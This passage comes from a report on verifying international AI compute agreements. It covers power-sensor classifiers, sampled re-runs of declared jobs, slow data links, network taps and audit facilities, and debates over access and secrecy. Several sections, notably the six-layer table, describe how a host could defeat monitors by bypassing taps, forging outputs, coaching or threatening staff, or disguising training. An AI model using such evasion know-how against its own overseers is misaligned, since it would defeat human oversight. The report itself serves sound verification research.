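- They should record on several days, because recordings from a single session flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days.
- They should test the program afterwards with training that closely resembles what a host might hide. Obvious training is too easy a test.

The experiment used one chip and one very small model. A commercial site may serve dozens of models and change them every few weeks, so inspectors would need to keep making new recordings.

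A classifier taken from another study can raise false alarms or miss hidden training. Kimpson ran the new recordings through two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One detected all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but also flagged every window of honest prompt reading. The other flagged only 2.4 percent of the prompt reading, but completely missed one of the three hidden runs.

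### Re-running a sample of declared jobs

If a host claims that it used 10,000 chips for three weeks to answer questions, inspectors can ask for some of the answers and check that the declared model produced them. Baker and colleagues call this partial re-execution, because inspectors repeat only randomly chosen parts of the declared work.

The outputs rarely match exactly. Computers round off long numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which changes with the number of other requests on the chip. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model was asked the same question 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness turned off, and gave 80 different answers.

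Their method allows for these small differences. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise before choosing the highest. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If the operator stores the seed, inspectors can recreate the noise and calculate, for each token *i*,

> zᵢ = model's score for i + temperature × noise for i

The temperature setting controls how varied the answers are. Inspectors then compare the highest *z* with the *z* of the token in the operator's record. The difference should be zero or very small. In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself, so a different model would have little chance of passing.

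Checking an answer is often three to five times as fast as writing it, because a model has to write one token at a time, while inspectors can feed in the finished answer all at once. Storage is also manageable. If each of 10,000 chips wrote 1,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token, the site would produce about 3.5 terabytes of text a day.

In the opening case, half of the inference declared over the past three weeks never happened. If inspectors chose five chip-hours at random from those weeks, they would have a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of choosing at least one false entry. To hide a false entry, the host would need outputs that the declared model could have written. The agreement could keep the host from producing these after the request by requiring it to file hashes of all its outputs every day. The recorder that Cankaya and colleagues propose for a site's network cables could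 supply similar evidence without relying on the host's filings.

A host could prepare genuine answers for the false entries, but the chips would not be training while they generated them. It could also generate a few answers and claim far more chip-hours than they took, or list the same answers twice. Inspectors would therefore have to time some of the re-runs and look for duplicates. Baker and colleagues also suggest that any model in large-scale use should have a declared training history, which would make a secretly trained model harder to use openly.

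For jobs declared as training, inspectors could repeat short stretches between checkpoints, as Shavit proposed. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that they could not just repeat the whole run, because two honest runs with different random starting weights end with different models, so there is no single correct result to compare. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) warns that rounding errors can also build up over a whole run until the final weights differ. Baker and colleagues note that a random sample can miss a forgery that leaves errors in only a few places.

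#### Using re-runs to limit hidden work

Re-running also makes a power meter more informative. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much extra computation a host could hide behind a declared job if inspectors knew only the total energy used. Two things limit it: the uncertainty about how much energy the declared job needed, and the chip time left over. The second limit is

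> hidden work ≤ (1 − h) × γ

where *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared job uses, and γ is how much faster the hidden work can run because it uses less precise numbers. Hidden work is measured against the chip's full capacity at the declared precision.

Based on measurements of A100 chips, the worst case was *h* = 0.42 and γ = 2, which gives a limit of 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. The energy reading therefore could not rule out hidden work larger than the chip's normal capacity. This is a cautious upper limit, but even a schedule designed to be physically realistic could hide work equal to 0.41 of that capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 when inspectors could re-run the declared job under matching conditions and the host accepted the study's other restrictions.

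If the same figure applied to the 20,000 chips in the opening case, the host could hide up to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations a month. The host would then need more than three months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, even if every hidden operation were useful.

### Data links too slow for training

Scher and Thiergart's proposal for slow links between groups of 128 chips relies on training having to move much more data than inference. They calculated the difference for Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights. Ordinary training would require each group to exchange about 131 gigabytes a second, about 1.5 million times the roughly 85 kilobytes a second of text that goes in and out during inference.

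Training methods designed for slow connections reduce that gap. Scher and Thiergart assumed that a host could exchange results a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold, which lowers the required bandwidth to 13.1 megabytes a second. They suggested a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, or 1 megabit, in each direction. This is enough for the text in their example but makes training about a hundred times slower, even with these methods. Splitting one model's layers between groups would not easily avoid the limit, because they estimated that it would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's original training.

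A host could still train inside a single group, where the links are fast. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 128 H100s would take about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

Scher and Thiergart thought the equipment could be ready in under two years, but the limit would interfere with legitimate work. Loading the full Llama model through such a link would take about 75 days, so operators would need a faster connection, perhaps every 48 hours, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody used it for training. Groups that generate text faster than in the 2024 example would also need more capacity.

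*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) objects that Google DeepMind has already cut the data that must pass between sites during training about a hundredfold. The proposed limit allows for savings of that size and more, but a further hundredfold cut would lower the requirement to 131 kilobytes a second, almost exactly the limit. Slow links would also do little about the mixed case of reinforcement learning, because chips that generate practice answers for a training run elsewhere only need to send out text.

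## How much access inspectors need and what hosts would accept

Power meters, network taps and re-runs of declared jobs can expose the run in the opening case only if the equipment and the filing rules are in place before the run begins. For that reason, proposals from 2025 and 2026 rely less on occasional visits and more on monitoring that never stops. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues could still take New START's 18 visits a year as a precedent. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence would keep verifiers on site all the time. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, goes into more detail and calls for continuous monitoring of:

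- everyone who enters or leaves the data center, and which devices they touch
- radio and sound signals from the servers, which could carry hidden messages
- the cables that connect the inspectors' equipment
- the outside perimeter.

This is a much greater burden on the host than a visit. An inspector sees the racks for a day, but a device on the network handles customers' requests and the company's own work all year. The host has to consider who built the device and what a rival could learn from it, especially after American technicians hid listening equipment in UNSCOM's camera system. The host or its government may also have to pay for the installation. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10 percent of what the monitored hardware cost, and ideally less than 1 percent. If the 20,000 chips in the opening case cost $40,000 each with their servers, the limits are $80 million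 and $8 million.

How much access inspectors need depends on the rule. Counting chips takes only a visit, while checking a ban on training requires power readings, taps or re-runs. Cankaya also wants the system to support a ban on certain uses of AI, such as covert influence campaigns. To enforce that ban, a person or program must examine what users asked for. Cankaya thinks total training compute and the split between training and inference are not enough to judge compliance with such rules, so the system should be able to identify every forward pass. A government that only wants to know whether its rival is training a large model could accept much less access.

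### One hidden run and six layers

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' work into checking that declared jobs are what the host claims, that known data centers run nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centers. Their six sources of evidence are meant to overlap, so that each could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, and the others would make up for its failures.

The table traces the hidden run in the opening case through the layers, assuming the host has relabeled three weeks of training on 10,000 chips as inference.

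| Layer | What could expose the run | How the host could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed logs of the code that ran | Tamper with chips that it owns and perhaps built |
| Network taps between chips | Regular exchanges of weight updates, which inference does not need | Use cables that bypass the taps |
| Power and other sensors | The rhythm of training, or millions of chip-hours that re-runs cannot confirm | Disguise the rhythm and forge outputs for the false jobs |
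| Whistleblower programs | An engineer who reports the run | Keep the team small and loyal, or threaten it |
| Interviews | Staff who disagree about what the chips were doing | Coach the staff, as Iraq coached its witnesses |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages or a source inside the company | Keep the project off ordinary networks |

If the three technical layers worked, they would probably catch this run, even if the host paused it on Monday. But they would record nothing if the host trained the same model at an undeclared site with unregistered chips. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could still reveal that run, though interviews would help only if inspectors already knew whom to question.

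If each layer has a 30 percent chance of catching a run and the layers fail independently, six layers together would catch it with probability 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 percent. For the undeclared site, the three human layers alone would give 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. The true figure for the human layers could be much lower, because they don't fail independently. A state that frightens its engineers into silence defeats both the whistleblower program and the interviews.

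Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever controls the equipment. A chip feature that reports violations might also let someone switch the chip off, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They would limit verification to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would spare small companies and universities.

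### Cankaya's design

Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that studies the risks of advanced AI. The design builds on the network recorder that Cankaya and colleagues proposed for a cluster's outside cables, in which the host keeps the data and the inspectors hold only hashes of it. The main question is how two hostile states could both rely on such a system. An audit works in three steps:

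1. The inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the host has to enter the matching data into a secure facility at the site, which has no connection to the outside.
2. Computers in the facility check that the data match the hashes and re-run the work to see whether it produces the recorded traffic.
3. The facility releases an answer in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand. Everything else stays inside.

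Neither state has to trust a chip the other made. Several processors from different suppliers compute each hash separately, and the two sides compare the results. The host also receives a copy of everything a tap sends out, so it can look for stolen data. Guards and cameras protect the equipment, because Cankaya doubts that seals or tamper-proof chips alone could stop a capable state in the near future.

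Cankaya assumes the worst about the host, which could be a government working secretly with all of its companies and the best hackers in the world. But the design doesn't need to make every violation impossible, because a cheating state has to stay hidden every time, while the inspectors need to catch it only once. On this reasoning, the system deters cheating when

> chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

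If the penalty for getting caught is 20 times what a state could gain from concealment, any chance of detection above 5 percent is enough to deter it, but if the penalty is only twice the gain, the chance has to be above 50 percent. No sensor will deter a state that believes a lead in AI is worth more than any penalty.

The proposal is a working draft with several acknowledged gaps. Cankaya calls the section on threats "under-developed" and does not explain how to protect the equipment while it is being made and installed. A host could build a copy of the whole system and practice attacking it in secret. Cankaya also leaves open how large a hidden run would have to be to matter, and how to tell cheating from a malfunction.

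This design does not cover undeclared data centers, because taps record only the links they are attached to. Finding those sites requires other methods.

### Plan A and its critics

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario with policy recommendations, gives monitoring a much larger role. Its "Plan A" is a deal in which the United States, China and other countries delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each side would also be able to destroy the other's AI hardware if the deal broke down.

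The plan's verification would begin with data centers that are allowed to run only inference. Operators would remove the fast network between racks and limit the speed of the remaining network. Inspectors would tap that network and re-run samples of the traffic with models from an approved list. Operators would also have to wipe each rack's memory periodically and prove they had done so.

The wipes make the speed limit much more effective. If a rack could send and receive only 10 megabytes a second, the 12-terabyte checkpoint in the opening case would take about two weeks to load. A daily wipe of the rack's memory would erase the run before the host could finish reloading it. The wipes would have to be frequent, because methods that move less data might let the host keep some progress.

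AI Futures Project estimates that, at best, the unmonitored share of the world's computing might stay as low as 0.1 percent. Out of 20 million chips, that would be 20,000, as many as at the site in the opening case.

The group has also proposed a smaller first step. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) suggests that AI companies regularly report how much of their computing power goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every slowdown short of switching off the chips needs such reports, because a company could get around almost any limit by using computing power that nobody effectively monitors.

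In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe the company database behind these reports, which records the chip-hours of every job. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of computing spent on improving AI capabilities from 66 to 20 percent. They concede that the basic audit is not robust enough to verify this cut when companies have a strong reason to cheat. With extra measures, they think the error could be about 6 percent.

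Critics of Plan A have objected to both its politics and its priorities. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the openness about how companies train AI but considers the plan only half of a deal. The plan describes in detail how governments would see all use of computing, but gives no procedures for making decisions. This omission is serious for inspections because someone has to decide whether a strange power reading justifies opening a building or punishing a state.

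Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, objects to putting most of the technical and political effort into sites that are allowed to run only inference. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. Plan A includes verified training as a later stage, so the disagreement is about what to work on first. A host may well refuse to give up all training in the meantime.

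### Secrets and the case for a feedback loop

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to tell whether a state is complying can also reveal its weaknesses, which the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies their argument to AI.

The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with the fermenters used in biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets. Daley places AI between the two. A large cluster is as visible as a silo, but it may serve customers, researchers and the military at the same time. Inspecting it could also reveal how quickly the state can bring computing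 into use and where its bottlenecks are.

An article in Lawfare is more hopeful. Cryptographic methods let a host run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is correct, while showing the other side only the result. The United States and China could then check each other without revealing their secrets, which would be much better than sending people to look at sensitive equipment.

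Daley accepts that such a proof can limit what one exchange reveals, but worries about what many exchanges reveal together. A year of totals from a site could show how often a company starts new experiments or how often its chips break down. Combined with satellite pictures and job advertisements, the totals might show much more. The host also has to allow for better AI that could analyze the stored reports ten years from now.

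Daley derives a feedback loop from this. A host that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the host more afraid of spying. AI speeds up the loop because it improves both monitoring and spying, so better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach.

This argument is plausible, but there is no AI agreement to test it on. UNSCOM's history partly supports it, since the spying affair gave Iraq a reason to refuse access. The INF Treaty is evidence against it. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for years, and the arrangement survived a dispute over an X-ray scanner, partly because the treaty limited what the inspectors could look at and the Soviets had their own inspection team in Utah.

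Daley's own remedy also relies on limiting what inspectors can see. The host should be able to check what the monitoring equipment collected and what the inspectors kept or passed on. Cankaya's taps would do part of this by giving the host a copy of everything they send. Daley considers such a separation unproven against a hostile state and expects it to slow the loop rather than break it.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) draw on experience with nuclear weapons. They advise against worst-case thinking and planning but acknowledge that governments find it hard to avoid when a technology is so consequential. They write that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification were political rather than technical, and they expect the same for AI.

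They also think that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of nuclear inspection. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian program stays civilian, whereas arms control treaties let states check each other. The difference matters because a company might tolerate an international agency that checks everyone, but be far more reluctant to let in officials from its government's main rival.

Cankaya's threat model looks like the worst-case planning that Panda and McKeon warn about, but the practical difference may be small because Cankaya also rejects perfect security as the goal. The important question is whether negotiators use the worst case to test the equipment or to justify refusing any agreement that might fail under it.

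Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about the technology. They found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified and think that states could eventually verify compliance with confidence if research and infrastructure advance substantially. According to a UN brief (2025), the amount of computing and its division between training and inference could be verified already or in the near future. That is reasonable for a cooperative host, but the disguises in the 2026 experiments show that verification is much harder when the host wants to deceive.

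### How large, how soon and how certain

These answers differ partly because they concern different violations. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for months. Scher and Thiergart want to make a prohibited run a hundred times slower, so that a 29-day run would take eight years. Dean and Larsen's 6 percent error could be tolerable at a single site. If the host in the opening case could hide 6 percent of its computing, it would have the equivalent of 1,200 chips and need about eight months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A company with a million chips could reach that total in five days by hiding the same percentage.

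Inspectors also have to find the run before the model is finished and copied. Daley writes that an inspection system that catches it only then provides "information, not a warning". Suppose a sensor raises an alarm on day 3 of a 29-day run. The host gets five days to explain, the inspectors spend a week re-running jobs, and both sides argue for another week about a visit. By then it is day 22. If the host can delay the visit for one more week, the model will be finished and copied.

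Early detection matters less if the agreement controls how models are used, because inspectors can still look for an illegal model after training. It matters most if each side fears that the other could gain a permanent lead from a single training run. Daley notes that in that case the leading state may not want any monitoring.

How much doubt governments will accept is the hardest of these questions to settle, as the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban showed. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven.

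Suppose there were 70 unexplained tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who chose at random would have a 4 percent chance of visiting the right place with three inspections, and a 10 percent chance with seven. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but the example shows why the two sides could not derive either number of inspections from seismology alone. According to Daley, each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

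Opponents of a full nuclear test ban could also point out that a country could cheat by setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, which would weaken the tremor. How well this would work depended on the rock, the construction and what other traces the test would leave, so opponents could assume conditions that favored the cheater while supporters stressed the difficulties. An AI agreement could stall in the same way over a classifier that misses one in twenty new disguises. Daley recommends that both sides agree on the threats first, have independent teams test them, and publish the uncertainty but not instructions for cheating.

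### Refusals, delays and ambiguous findings

Refusals are the simplest case if the agreement deals with them in advance. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. Inspectors would not then have to prove what was in the building. The rule would have to allow for real emergencies, such as a fire, but only up to a deadline.

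The seriousness of a delay depends on what other evidence inspectors have. If they rely on seeing what the chips are doing when they arrive, a half-hour wait at the gate can make the visit useless. A delay of a few hours has little effect on the evidence about past work when sealed meters and taps have been recording for months. Continuous monitoring could therefore spare the host some surprise visits and disputes over entry, which is one of the few ways it reduces the burden on the host. Inspectors would still need prompt access when they suspect that someone is tampering with the equipment or moving chips.

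Ambiguous findings are likely to be the most common. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. If one check in a million failed because of a harmless fault, five million checks would produce five failures every day. Inspectors who treated each of them as a deliberate violation would soon wreck the agreement, but a host that could blame every failure on a fault would be free to cheat. Cankaya proposes two remedies:

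- Both sides test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms it produces and why.
- They agree on a series of steps, each revealing more than the one before, that has to end with a finding of either error or cheating.

The second remedy may be too much to ask, because some evidence will stay unclear however much the host reveals. UNSCOM never established what had happened to all of Iraq's weapons. An agreement could allow a finding of "unresolved" that leads to more frequent visits or extra sensors at that site. Daley similarly favors graduated consequences, from closer inspection to suspending the other side's access to markets. A mild response to an unclear finding would also give an honest host less reason to contest it.

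### What exists in December 2026

Researchers have tested several components separately, but apparently nobody has tested a complete system against a determined host at a working data center with thousands of chips.

| Component | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Power sensors | Tests on real chips, including Kimpson's 23.4 hours of recordings, but only simulations for a whole site |
| Re-running declared jobs | Working experiments with inference, while training is harder to check |
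| Proofs of inference | A first system, described below |
| Memory wipes | A first test that took about a day per rack and left over 100 terabytes unwiped |
| Network taps and secure facilities | Designs that could use existing parts |
| Chip security features | In commercial use, but not secure enough against a state that owns the chips |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Precedents in other fields, and no need for new technology |

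In November, the AI company Anthropic presented FlashProve, a new proof system. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a company can commit to a model and later prove that this model produced a given answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify a slowdown. They would be strong evidence that a declared answer was genuine, but they cannot show that the other chips in the building were idle.

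The memory wipes need to become much faster. If a wipe takes a day, wiping a rack every day would leave it no time to do any work. Most of the leftover data could be on the racks' disk drives, so keeping the drives elsewhere might solve much of the problem.

Interest in the field grew during 2026. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at a workshop on producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such tools.

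The components are not ready to deploy, which affects what a host would have to accept if an agreement came soon. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch data centers off and check with inspectors and satellites. David is not a specialist, but the state of the components supports this view. Inspectors could confirm that a site is off with a meter and a few visits, so they would need very little access to its secrets. But the host would lose the income from its chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 20,000 chips in the opening case could earn about $350 million a year, more than four times the $80 million that Cankaya would allow for monitoring equipment.
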